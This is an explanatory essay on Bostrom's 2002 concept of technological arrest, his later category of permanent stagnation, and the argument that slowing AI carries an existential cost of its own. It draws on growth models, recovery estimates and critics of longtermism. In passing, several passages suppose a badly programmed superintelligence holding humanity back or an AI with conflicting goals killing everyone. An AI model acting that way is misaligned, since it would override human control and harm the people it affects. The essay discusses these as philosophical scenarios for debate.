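# Technological arrest: Bostrom's 2002 "crunch" and the stagnation argument against slowing AI

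## What Bostrom's 2002 paper says about technological arrest

"Technological arrest" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a future in which humanity survives but never becomes much more capable than it is now, because the technology needed to do so proves too difficult. He introduced the term in 2002, in a survey of ways the human future could go permanently wrong. The idea matters today mainly because of artificial intelligence. If a future without further progress is a disaster of the same kind as extinction, slowing or halting AI might carry an existential risk of its own, and some people now argue that it does. Bostrom wrote very little about arrest, and he listed deliberately stopping progress separately.

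Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, begins by classifying harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death here, since his examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent severe brain injury. He formally defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the study of existential risk as a unified field to this paper. They point out that earlier writers had mostly worried about extinction, the collapse of civilization or some particular threat, whereas Bostrom's subject was anything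 that would keep humanity from fulfilling its potential.

Bostrom sorts the possible disasters into four categories, with names taken partly from T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men". A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate. For example, somebody might release microscopic self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere. In a crunch, human life goes on in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into what he calls posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives than ours. A nuclear war would lead to a crunch if the survivors' descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilization. In a shriek, posthumanity does arrive, but only as a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable. This could happen if a single human mind, copied into a computer, made itself superhumanly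 intelligent and ran the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly loses nearly everything we value, perhaps because minds that devote no resources to play outcompete those that do.

Why is a crunch on this list at all? People survive it, and they might even live well. Bostrom does not set the reasoning out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. An outcome is an existential disaster if it permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.
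2. Becoming posthuman is so large a part of that potential that losing the chance for good is a drastic loss.
3. In a crunch, humanity loses the chance for good.
4. Therefore a crunch is an existential disaster, however many people survive it and however content they are.

Steps 1 and 3 are true by definition, so the argument depends on step 2, which Bostrom does not argue for in the paper. Beard and Torres trace his idea of potential to two prior commitments. One is total utilitarianism, the view that more good lives are better, which makes a future with vastly more people vastly better. The other is transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits. A reader who holds neither view may see no reason to accept step 2.

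Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this approach puts a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress in the same class as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find that hard to accept, though they grant that an unrepresentative view is not necessarily false. Their objection still identifies the weak point in the approach, because calling a crunch a "disaster" is a value judgement. Someone could agree with Bostrom on every fact about a crunch and deny that it would be a catastrophe.

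The definition puts a crunch and extinction above the same threshold, but it doesn't by itself make them equally bad. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom offers a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible. He counts any future that avoids existential disaster as okay. Anyone who follows the rule strictly will therefore count a crunch and a bang as equal failures, though Bostrom adds that the rule has no absolute validity.

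### The five crunches

The first crunch Bostrom lists is resource depletion or ecological destruction, which he discusses mainly as an obstacle to recovery. High-tech civilization is using up the resources it depends on. If some other cataclysm then destroyed our technology, the survivors might be unable to rebuild because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals their ancestors used would be gone. Bostrom adds that good records of what we once knew how to do would make rebuilding easier.

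Bostrom next describes a "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium" that stops technological progress. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to make its rule proof against revolt. His literary example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A world government may not be necessary. Many regions today have great difficulty building institutions that support growth, and in many places in the past progress stood still or went backwards for long periods. He concludes that progress may be less inevitable than it looks. This is suggestive evidence for a crunch at best, because those standstills were local and a crunch has to be worldwide and permanent.

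Third, Bostrom discusses "dysgenic" pressures, a term he puts in quotation marks. If intellectually talented people had fewer children than others for long enough, the species might evolve to be less intelligent and more fertile. He then largely discounts this risk. IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, though he leaves open whether the rise reflected real gains in important abilities. He adds that genetic engineering may soon let parents choose their children's traits, and that natural selection in humans is so slow that he expects other developments to make the question moot.

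Technological arrest is the fourth crunch, and its entry is one sentence long. Bostrom writes that the "sheer technological difficulties in making the transition to the posthuman world" might prove so great that humanity never gets there. He gives no example, mechanism or reference to other work. Presumably people keep trying and fail because the problem is too hard, not because anyone forbids the work or resources run out.

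The fifth entry, "something unforeseen", is a catch-all, but its footnote concerns AI. Bostrom imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely, and he doubts that this "could count as a whimper". He must have meant "crunch", since a whimper requires a posthuman civilization and the footnote is attached to the list of crunches. He argues that such a machine would probably be a form of posthumanity itself, which would make the outcome a shriek. The outcome would be a crunch only if the machine were too limited to count as posthuman.

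### Too hard, or forbidden

Later summaries tend to blur these entries. Moore (2016), in a popular guide to the four categories, omits the world government and says arrest ends in "stagnation and eventual collapse", although Bostrom's sentence doesn't mention collapse. Bloom, Pace and colleagues, in *Existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, put exhausted resources, social or governmental pressure and technical difficulty into a single sentence. They also say the difficulty defeats humanity "before the creation of a superintelligence", a condition that Bostrom did not set. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses an even shorter phrase, "technological or social stagnation". Such brevity is fair enough in a quick sketch of the category, but someone who knows only the short versions could easily suppose that Bostrom had treated banning a technology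 and failing to invent it as one scenario.

Bostrom is partly to blame for the confusion over what "technological arrest" covers. In section 8.6, which assesses how likely the various disasters are, he argues that we should not blame technology for imposing big existential risks. Under his definition, "a failure to develop technological civilization" would already be an existential disaster, which he identifies in brackets as a crunch, "technological arrest". He therefore reasons that technology gives us at least some chance of avoiding existential disaster, whereas we would have none without it. Here the term seems to include any failure to develop, whatever the cause. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he claims that human activities produce the top risks in all four categories, and in note 19, attached to his list of exceptions, he writes that arrest "couldn't properly be said to be caused by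 our activities".

Put side by side, the commitments are these:

- (a) Any permanent failure to develop technological civilization is technological arrest.
- (b) Our activities never cause technological arrest.
- (c) Our activities could cause a permanent failure to develop, for instance through a world government.

Claims (a), (b) and (c) cannot all be true. Bostrom can hardly give up (c), because it is his own second crunch. Calling a failure to develop technology an omission rather than an activity would not reconcile the other two with it, because a government that polices every laboratory on Earth is acting. Claim (a) is easier to drop. In section 8.6 Bostrom is defending technology against a charge, and any crunch would serve that defence, so the words in brackets are probably a loose label for the whole category. Claim (b) agrees with the entry in the list, since how hard a problem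 is does not depend on us. I think most readers of the two passages would agree that the narrow reading is better, though a footnote and a single sentence are not much evidence.

On that reading, a deliberate halt to AI belongs under the second crunch, since people would be refusing to build something they might well have been able to build. To qualify, the halt must be permanent, the social order behind it must be stable, and it must close off posthumanity, not just one kind of machine. Bostrom remarks only that long delays might count as a shriek for people now alive. In 2002 he also considered genetic engineering, nanomedicine and the uploading of human minds as routes to posthumanity, so a world that gave up advanced AI but kept those routes open would not obviously be in a crunch.

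The two scenarios also call for different evidence. The chance of arrest depends on how hard the remaining scientific and engineering problems are, while the chance of a permanent prohibition depends on whether any political order could enforce it forever. Signs that advanced AI is feasible count against arrest, but a prohibition would only matter if advanced AI were feasible.

Bostrom later repeated the broad claim without the confusing label. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, says that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity cannot fully realize its potential without it. In the same answer, he grants that it makes good sense to try to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons. By then he had also redrawn the four categories around technological maturity.

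### The weight Bostrom gave it

Bostrom gives no probability for a crunch in the 2002 paper. He thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of all kinds of existential disaster together below 25 percent, but he considers a crunch much less likely than a bang. He advises keeping the possibility of a crunch in mind without letting it play a dominant role in our thinking "at this point". He adds that crunches would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially "for some reason". Because he does not restrict the reason, a deliberate slowdown of AI could meet this condition if it substantially slowed development as a whole. He does not say what he would expect a closer look to find.

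Bostrom says he tried to rank the risks in each category by approximate probability, though he offers the ranking of the bangs more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. Technological arrest is fourth of the five crunches. It comes after "dysgenic" pressures, which he has just given three reasons not to worry about, so on a strict reading he thought arrest very unlikely. The ranking is too rough to support firm conclusions, but it puts a static social order two places above technical difficulty, which suggests that Bostrom worried more about political causes of stalled progress than technical ones.

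Bostrom's policy advice is mostly about the order in which technologies arrive. He doubts that anyone can permanently hold back a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He recommends what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. With nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. In biology, he wants to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

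Bostrom puts superintelligence on the list of things to speed up, although he also ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs and second among the shrieks. He reasons that we will have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", and that getting it early would help with other dangers. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period in which destructive robots exist and adequate defences do not. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allows one main exception, for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

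In this argument, Bostrom wants superintelligence early because other things might kill us first, not because he fears a crunch. His phrase "no matter what" even assumes that nobody will permanently stop superintelligence. He also doesn't discuss whether it would be less dangerous if people had longer to prepare. If it would, an early arrival would lower some risks and raise another, and the paper gives no numbers for comparing them.

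## Permanent stagnation, and whether progress could stop by itself

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He defines maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilization could presumably settle other star systems with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. Bostrom explains in a note that it doesn't have to do any of these things, as long as it could develop the capabilities quickly and easily if it decided to.

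This is a much higher standard than posthumanity. A society of long-lived, enhanced people that stalled far below the feasible maximum would not have counted as a crunch under the 2002 definition, but it would count as stagnation under the new one. Bostrom also points out that the new category is purely descriptive, so deciding whether humanity has stagnated requires no value judgement.

Permanent stagnation comes in three forms. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never gets it back. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity dies out without reaching maturity.

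Bostrom doesn't say where the five crunches of 2002 fit in his later categories, but most are easy to place. Resource depletion and "dysgenic" decline now belong under unrecovered collapse, because his examples of what might prevent recovery include the permanent loss of a critical resource and an irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool. The static world government is his one example of a plateau. Technological arrest also fits best under plateauing, although he doesn't mention technical difficulty there. His 2002 footnote to "something unforeseen" described a superintelligence that holds humanity back, which probably no longer counts as permanent stagnation. By "humanity" he now means all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a superintelligence that could quickly invent everything else would already make civilization mature, however badly things went for people. Recurrent collapse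 has no counterpart in the 2002 list.

Arrest in the literal sense does not fit easily under the new definition. Suppose the step to posthumanity is so hard that nobody could ever take it, however long they tried. Then nothing beyond that step is feasible, and a civilization that has gone as far as it can has reached its feasible maximum. It would count as mature, not stagnant. Bostrom's description of the maximum as what humanity could achieve "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters" supports the same conclusion. To keep arrest as an existential risk, we have to read "feasible" as "allowed by physics and the available materials", so that something can be feasible and still stay out of reach forever.

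### How long a plateau could last

Bostrom's most general argument against plateaus and endless cycles is that they would have to last a very long time. He pictures humanity in a narrow band of technological levels, between the minimum needed for survival and technological maturity. The longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay inside the band throughout. Eventually it either reaches maturity or collapses permanently, perhaps to extinction. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had already given the mathematical condition for cycles of collapse. If every period brings some chance of leaving the band, humanity will leave it with probability one, unless those chances shrink towards zero fast enough.

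Stagnation would have to be extremely stable to be permanent. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill assumes that humans could live on Earth for perhaps another 500 million years, a deliberately cautious figure. For a plateau to have even odds of lasting that long, the chance of leaving it would have to average about one in 720 million per year. Even if the chance of leaving were one in a thousand per century, the plateau would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years.

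If a political order holds a plateau in place, each new generation has to maintain it, so some chance of escape seems likely to remain, even if a single world government would have no outside rivals to overtake it. A technical barrier that is impossible to overcome needs no maintenance, and the chance of getting past it would stay at zero however much time passed. Anyone who thinks there is a one percent chance that such a barrier exists should therefore keep giving one percent to the possibility that humanity never gets past it, no matter how long the future is.

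A civilization can also leave the band by going extinct instead of reaching maturity. A barrier to progress therefore only has to hold until something kills everyone for humanity to lose everything above the plateau permanently. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied the collapse of civilization, puts the natural risk of extinction at one in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If that were the only danger, a plateau with a one in 100,000 yearly chance of giving way to maturity would do so about nine times in ten. With an added man-made extinction risk of one in a thousand per year, the same plateau would end in extinction about 99 times in 100. Bostrom's argument gives us good reason to doubt that plateaus last, but it doesn't show whether they end in maturity or extinction.

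### Whether the remaining steps are too hard

In the 2009 paper, Bostrom returned to the idea of arrest and argued that it was unlikely. He also proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will at some unspecified date obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is "possible" if it is consistent with physical law and material constraints. He reasons that general advances in instruments and understanding make neglected routes to a capability easier, until even a tiny effort is enough.

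Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. People might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Or a technology might be possible but so difficult that even unlimited effort would never produce it. If posthumanity depended on such a technology, the result would be arrest. So using the conjecture as evidence against arrest assumes what it is meant to prove.

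Bostrom has a separate argument that doesn't beg the question. If progress only requires many hard but feasible steps, it will take a long time, but humanity can still finish. To stop progress permanently, the difficulty would have to be one that we couldn't break into steps. Perhaps every route requires an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that added safety mechanisms often backfire in complex systems because they create new ways for things to go wrong, and Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has hit a kind of complexity barrier. Bostrom finds such arguments problematic. He adds that biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and any other route would all have to fail for progress to stop permanently.

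That last point is strong if the routes are independent, but less so if they share an obstacle, for instance if all of them required engineers to understand systems too complex for any human mind. AI doesn't fit that example well, because engineers train modern systems by adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time and don't need to understand the result to improve it.

### Costlier ideas and fewer people

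The conjecture only applies while development continues, and there is better evidence that development could slow or stop than that it will meet an insuperable barrier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, it finds that research effort rose while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of slower progress per researcher but not of a halt, because more researchers made up the difference.

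But what if the number of researchers stopped growing? Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses this equation:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people, all of whom can have ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra people help, and α is a constant. Jones draws on the case studies by Bloom and colleagues to set β at about 3 when λ is 1. With those values, each time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. If the population is constant, growth slows but never stops, and living standards rise without bound.

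Growth without bound can still be very slow. If knowledge starts out growing at one percent a year and the population stays constant, the equation gives a stock of knowledge (1 + 0.03t)^(1/3) times today's after t years. It doubles in about 230 years, but it takes 2,100 years to reach four times today's level, and after 500 million years it is only about 250 times today's level. A formula fitted to decades of data shouldn't be trusted over such a period, but the calculation shows a gap in Bostrom's reasoning about feasible steps. If each step requires enough additional effort compared with the last, progress can continue for as long as the Earth is habitable and still amount to a plateau.

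Jones is mainly interested in what happens if the population shrinks. In the data he used, women in most rich countries were already having fewer than two children on average, with rates of 1.8 in the United States and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If income starts out growing by one percent a year while the population falls by one percent a year, income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above its present level. In older models, where ideas don't get harder to find, it levels off at about 2.7 times the present level. Jones says knowledge would cover half the distance to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a population falling by half a percent a year. For a one percent fall, it gives about 50 to 75 years.

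Jones also considers what happens when families choose how many children to have, and finds that a society can wait too long to change course. Once productivity growth has fallen below roughly 0.1 percent a year, even the best possible population policy ends in decline, because so much knowledge has accumulated per person that additional people's ideas are worth very little.

In this model, progress stops permanently as the population dies out. Eight billion people declining by one percent a year would be down to one person in about 2,300 years, so what Jones calls the "Empty Planet" is a slow extinction during which progress levels off. If the population settled at any level above zero, progress would continue slowly. The decline could end in extinction only if no group with large families survived anywhere. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, a shorter 2009 chapter with the same title as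 his longer paper, mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that keeps growing despite many defections because its women have nine children on average. Jones raises the possibility that evolution will favour such groups, and says plainly that his results are not a forecast.

### Starting again without coal

A catastrophe could also end progress by destroying the society that produces it. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe The Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover. In a video script summarizing his chapter, A Happier World considers a disaster that kills 99 percent of people. That would leave 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but these survivors would have our machines, buildings and knowledge. The main worry is that easily accessible coal is running out. Survivors might find renewable energy hard to recreate at first, and without that coal they would have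 great trouble industrializing again.

Dartnell's *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) may be the fullest case for pessimism about fuel. MacAskill called it the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of, and he read it as concluding that industrializing again without fossil fuels would be difficult. That is far from saying it would be impossible. Charcoal and water power might replace some of the coal, and ruined cities would contain a great deal of metal already mined and refined.

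Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several places, so she expects it to return fairly soon wherever the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is hard to know how lucky we were. Her best guess is that the conditions for one arise about 10,000 years after farming begins, but if our history was unusually fortunate, the figure could be 90,000. Leftover tools and books should speed recovery, so her final estimates are shorter, at 100 to 3,700 years on favourable assumptions and 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic ones. Comparing these times with the natural risk of extinction, she puts the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 percent.

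Those odds measure only the chance that nature won't kill everyone within the estimated recovery time, and the calculation assumes that recovery would happen within it. When Rodriguez posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She has since become more worried, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, commented under the script from A Happier World that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. That seems right. The shortage of easy fuel is a reason to expect a long halt, perhaps a very long one, but the halt would become permanent only if humanity went extinct before recovering or if no substitute ever worked.

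### AI and the supply of researchers

Jones acknowledges that AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising while the population falls. In his equation, N would then include machines as well as people, and companies can add machines much faster than families can raise researchers.

This has already begun in mathematics, where AI systems have proved some theorems that had been open for decades. Proofs suit machines well because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. But a new AI training method has to be tested on expensive hardware, so adding more artificial researchers might not help much if experiments are the bottleneck.

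The pace of progress is also a poor measure of how much AI contributes. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to maintain the same rate of progress, and AI could be supplying some of that effort even where progress looks no faster.

All of this bears on how fast progress will be over the next few years. To support arrest, someone would have to show that machines will never learn to do the parts of research they now do badly. Jones's stagnation is a much more serious prospect if the population keeps shrinking and machines do no research, either because they can't or because people don't let them.

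## The argument that slowing AI risks permanent stagnation

People might refuse to let machines do research even if the machines could do it well. Some writers treat that possibility as a reason not to slow AI, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Never reaching technological maturity would be a loss on the scale of human extinction.
2. Humanity cannot reach technological maturity without advanced AI.
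3. Slowing AI raises the chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI.
4. Therefore slowing AI has an existential cost, which we should weigh against whatever risk it removes.

The three premises support only a modest conclusion. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent ban by one. Someone who accepts all three premises and thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should still want that pause.

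### From "permafrost" to "dark age"

Bostrom has made this argument himself, though cautiously. In November 2023 he told UnHerd, a British online magazine, that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thinks all paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He had begun to worry that public alarm might overshoot, and that AI could become so stigmatized that nobody dared say anything good about it, which might lead to a permanent ban, or "permafrost", as he called it. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. In a 2025 interview he said that permanently failing to build superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

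The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented the 2023 remarks as an about-face and recast the permafrost as "a dark age of technological stagnation". The article's evidence is that fear did great harm by holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Those cases show that opposition can delay a technology for decades, but progress in general continued. The article also dismisses the danger from superintelligence as purely theoretical, although a permanent dark age has no precedent either.

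People who are far more worried about AI than Bostrom also accept premise 1. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a blog commentary on the interview, quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought nearly all of the future's value would be lost if no one ever built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities). He disagrees with Bostrom about the odds, since he thinks society is much more likely to do too little about AI than too much.

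These writers don't appeal to Bostrom's 2002 entry on technological arrest. They mostly use his later definition of existential risk or the philosopher Toby Ord's, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp do quote the 2002 passage about failing to develop technological civilization, but they replace its bracketed mention of "technological arrest" with an ellipsis. The omission matters little, because a ban on AI fits a separate crunch on Bostrom's list, in which people stop progress on purpose.

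### Whether a stagnant world is a disaster

Proponents usually support premise 1 by comparing two futures. In one, an AI whose goals conflict with ours kills everyone this century. In the other, humanity never builds advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. Suppose the second future realizes a ten-millionth of one percent of the possible value, and a good future would realize half. Compared with the good future, extinction loses all of the value and stagnation loses 99.9999998 percent of it, so the two look like disasters of the same size.

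Those percentages can obscure how many people would live in the stagnant world. With eight billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years, 100,000 years would contain about ten trillion lives. Whether that number is negligible depends on what we compare it with. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, and ten trillion is a thousandth of that. They also cite Bostrom's figure of 10^58 happy simulated lives if our descendants settle space and run minds on computers, of which ten trillion is a negligible fraction.

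On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, extinction this century could kill billions of them. Stagnation would deprive them of the gains in health and wealth that AI might have brought, which could be large, but most of them would live out ordinary lives. The comparison between stagnation and extinction therefore needs an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist.

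Even on the impersonal view, the comparison implies something few people would accept. If the only alternative to building AI were never building it, then on these numbers building it would be the better choice as long as the chance of success was better than one in 500 million. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, by contrast, describes a permanent failure to build AGI as tragic but far less tragic than everyone dying, and puts the highest risk worth accepting to avoid that failure somewhere above 2 percent and far below 50. Anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability and has those preferences must value a world without AGI more than half as much as a future in which AI goes well, and so does not hold premise 1.

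The critics reject the scale on which the two futures look alike. Cremer and Kemp point out that someone who thinks our potential lies in overcoming our biology will see a risk in slowing technology, while someone else may see the risk in speeding it up. They add that under Bostrom's definition, failing to build dangerous technologies is itself an existential risk, so there is no safe way to avoid building them. They have some evidence that the underlying values are unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence bears mainly on who should decide about AI.

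Émile Torres's attack is sharper. In Mindplex's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres says that existential risk originally meant anything that might stop us from creating a posthuman civilization. That fits Bostrom's 2002 account of a crunch, though not his general definition of existential risk. In *Against longtermism*, Torres calls it dangerous to put humanity's "supposed potential above all else". The worry clearly applies here, because if a contented world without AI is about as bad as extinction, avoiding it could justify gambling with the lives of everyone in it.

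Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that newer formulations, especially Ord's, avoid them. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out what its potential is afterwards. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They seem to be right about AI, since a permanent ban would destroy our potential if that potential includes what only superintelligence could bring, but otherwise might not.

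Bostrom could reply by drawing on his 2013 paper, which treats permanent stagnation as a descriptive category and says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. He can therefore classify the contented world as stagnant without disparaging the people who live in it. But this reply helps the definition more than the argument. Premise 1, that stagnation would be a terrible loss, is a value judgement and doesn't follow from a descriptive category. If "existential catastrophe" is only a label for certain outcomes, showing that a ban on AI would lead to one does not yet give us a reason to avoid the ban.

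### Whether maturity requires AI

Advanced AI would help humanity reach technological maturity. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that humanity can't reach it without advanced AI. The difference matters because a society that gave up AI might have hundreds of millions of years to find another way.

A civilization that could never build superintelligence would presumably not be technologically mature, so part of the claim is true by definition. But maturity requires only the ability to build it, so a civilization that knew how but banned it would still be mature if it had developed every other capability. A ban on AI leads to permanent stagnation only if it also puts other capabilities out of reach or destroys the knowledge needed to build AI.

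Humanity might still be able to settle other star systems under a ban on superintelligence. Running those settlements would probably take machines that can act without instructions from Earth, since a signal takes years to arrive. Such machines would need autonomy, but not superintelligence, and a ban might allow specialized systems while forbidding general ones.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, doubts that specialized systems would be enough. In a reply to a reader, he says he expects AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that medical progress depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI machines, because they also required other industries, such as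 large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks that what makes AI systems useful also makes them dangerous.

If Barnett is right, a ban on general AI would give up most of the speed that AI could bring. But his example doesn't show that AI is necessary, since people built the helium plants and MRI machines decades later without AGI.

Jones's equation gives premise 2 better support. With a constant population and no artificial researchers, knowledge might grow too slowly for people to reach maturity while the Earth is habitable, though nobody knows how much knowledge that would take.

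A weaker version of the premise, which is easier to defend, is that without AI humanity might take so long to reach maturity that something else would probably destroy it first. This version requires only that AI be a great help, but it also assumes that staying in the world's current state is dangerous.

### Whether it is safe to stand still

In 2013 Bostrom illustrated that claim with a rocket. A rocket on the launch pad can stay there for a long time, and a rocket in deep space can keep coasting, but one in mid-air is using up its fuel. The pilot could keep it up longer by throttling back until it barely hovered, but it would still crash when the tank was empty. The pilot would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. The analogy shows how slowing down could be the dangerous choice, but it doesn't establish that humanity is in mid-air or that there is a safe place to coast.

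Halting a technology may not keep everything else the same. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so blocking reactors led to more coal use. Halting AI would likewise leave people free to misuse existing systems. The post nevertheless concludes that this is a "risk-risk tradeoff" in which standing still is sometimes better.

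In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom renewed his 2002 argument for getting superintelligence early, so that it can deal with the dangers of biotechnology and nanotechnology. If each of the three technologies carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity has about a 73 percent chance of surviving all three in turn, but a 90 percent chance if AI comes first and removes the other two risks. He concedes that we also need time to prepare for AI, which could reverse the result. If AI carries a 30 percent risk now and a 5 percent risk after long preparation, putting it last gives a 77 percent chance of survival, compared with 70 percent for putting it first.

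Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, supply the mathematics for the claim that standing still is unsafe. They use a narrower notion of existential catastrophe than Bostrom's: extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A contented plateau doesn't count, so their case against stagnation does without premise 1. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe (the hazard, δ) depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, δ stays constant, and the chance of surviving for t years is

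S(t) = e^(−δt)

Under any constant hazard above zero, humanity's chance of survival falls towards zero over time. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. Bostrom made a similar point informally when he told UnHerd that our civilization was unlikely to stay on track for the thousand years that some people might want to wait.

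The 0.1 percent is an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to match a much-cited figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The result that survival becomes impossible also sounds worse than it is, since it would hold even if the hazard were one in a billion a year. The important question is how long a stagnant world would last. Humanity would have an 89 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years if the total hazard were only the natural risk of about one in 870,000 a year, but practically no chance if it were 0.1 percent a year.

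This makes it awkward to combine the hazard model with the comparison used for premise 1. If people live well for 100,000 years, the background risk must be very low, so stagnation is fairly safe. If the background risk is high, the stagnant world is closer to a slow extinction, which is bad whether or not one accepts a disputed idea of potential.

Growth reduces risk in the model for two reasons. The total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Richer people also have more to lose and value additional consumption less, so they will give up more of it for safety. In one simulation, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent, compared with zero under permanent stagnation.

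But people might make a stagnant world safer without new technology, for example by dismantling nuclear weapons or policing laboratories better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time independently of technology, so that the hazard in year t is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology. They use it to show that faster progress can raise the total risk. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t) or faster, catastrophe is certain. If A stays fixed at 1, however, the total risk is finite and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. Policy probably can't keep cutting the hazard forever, but a few large cuts would let a stagnant world last much longer.

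### When the danger comes from the advance

In all of this, risk comes from having a technology, but the dangerous part may be developing it. In conference slides on the same model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". They represent this kind of danger by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The hazard is then zero when speed is zero, so complete stagnation is the safest course.

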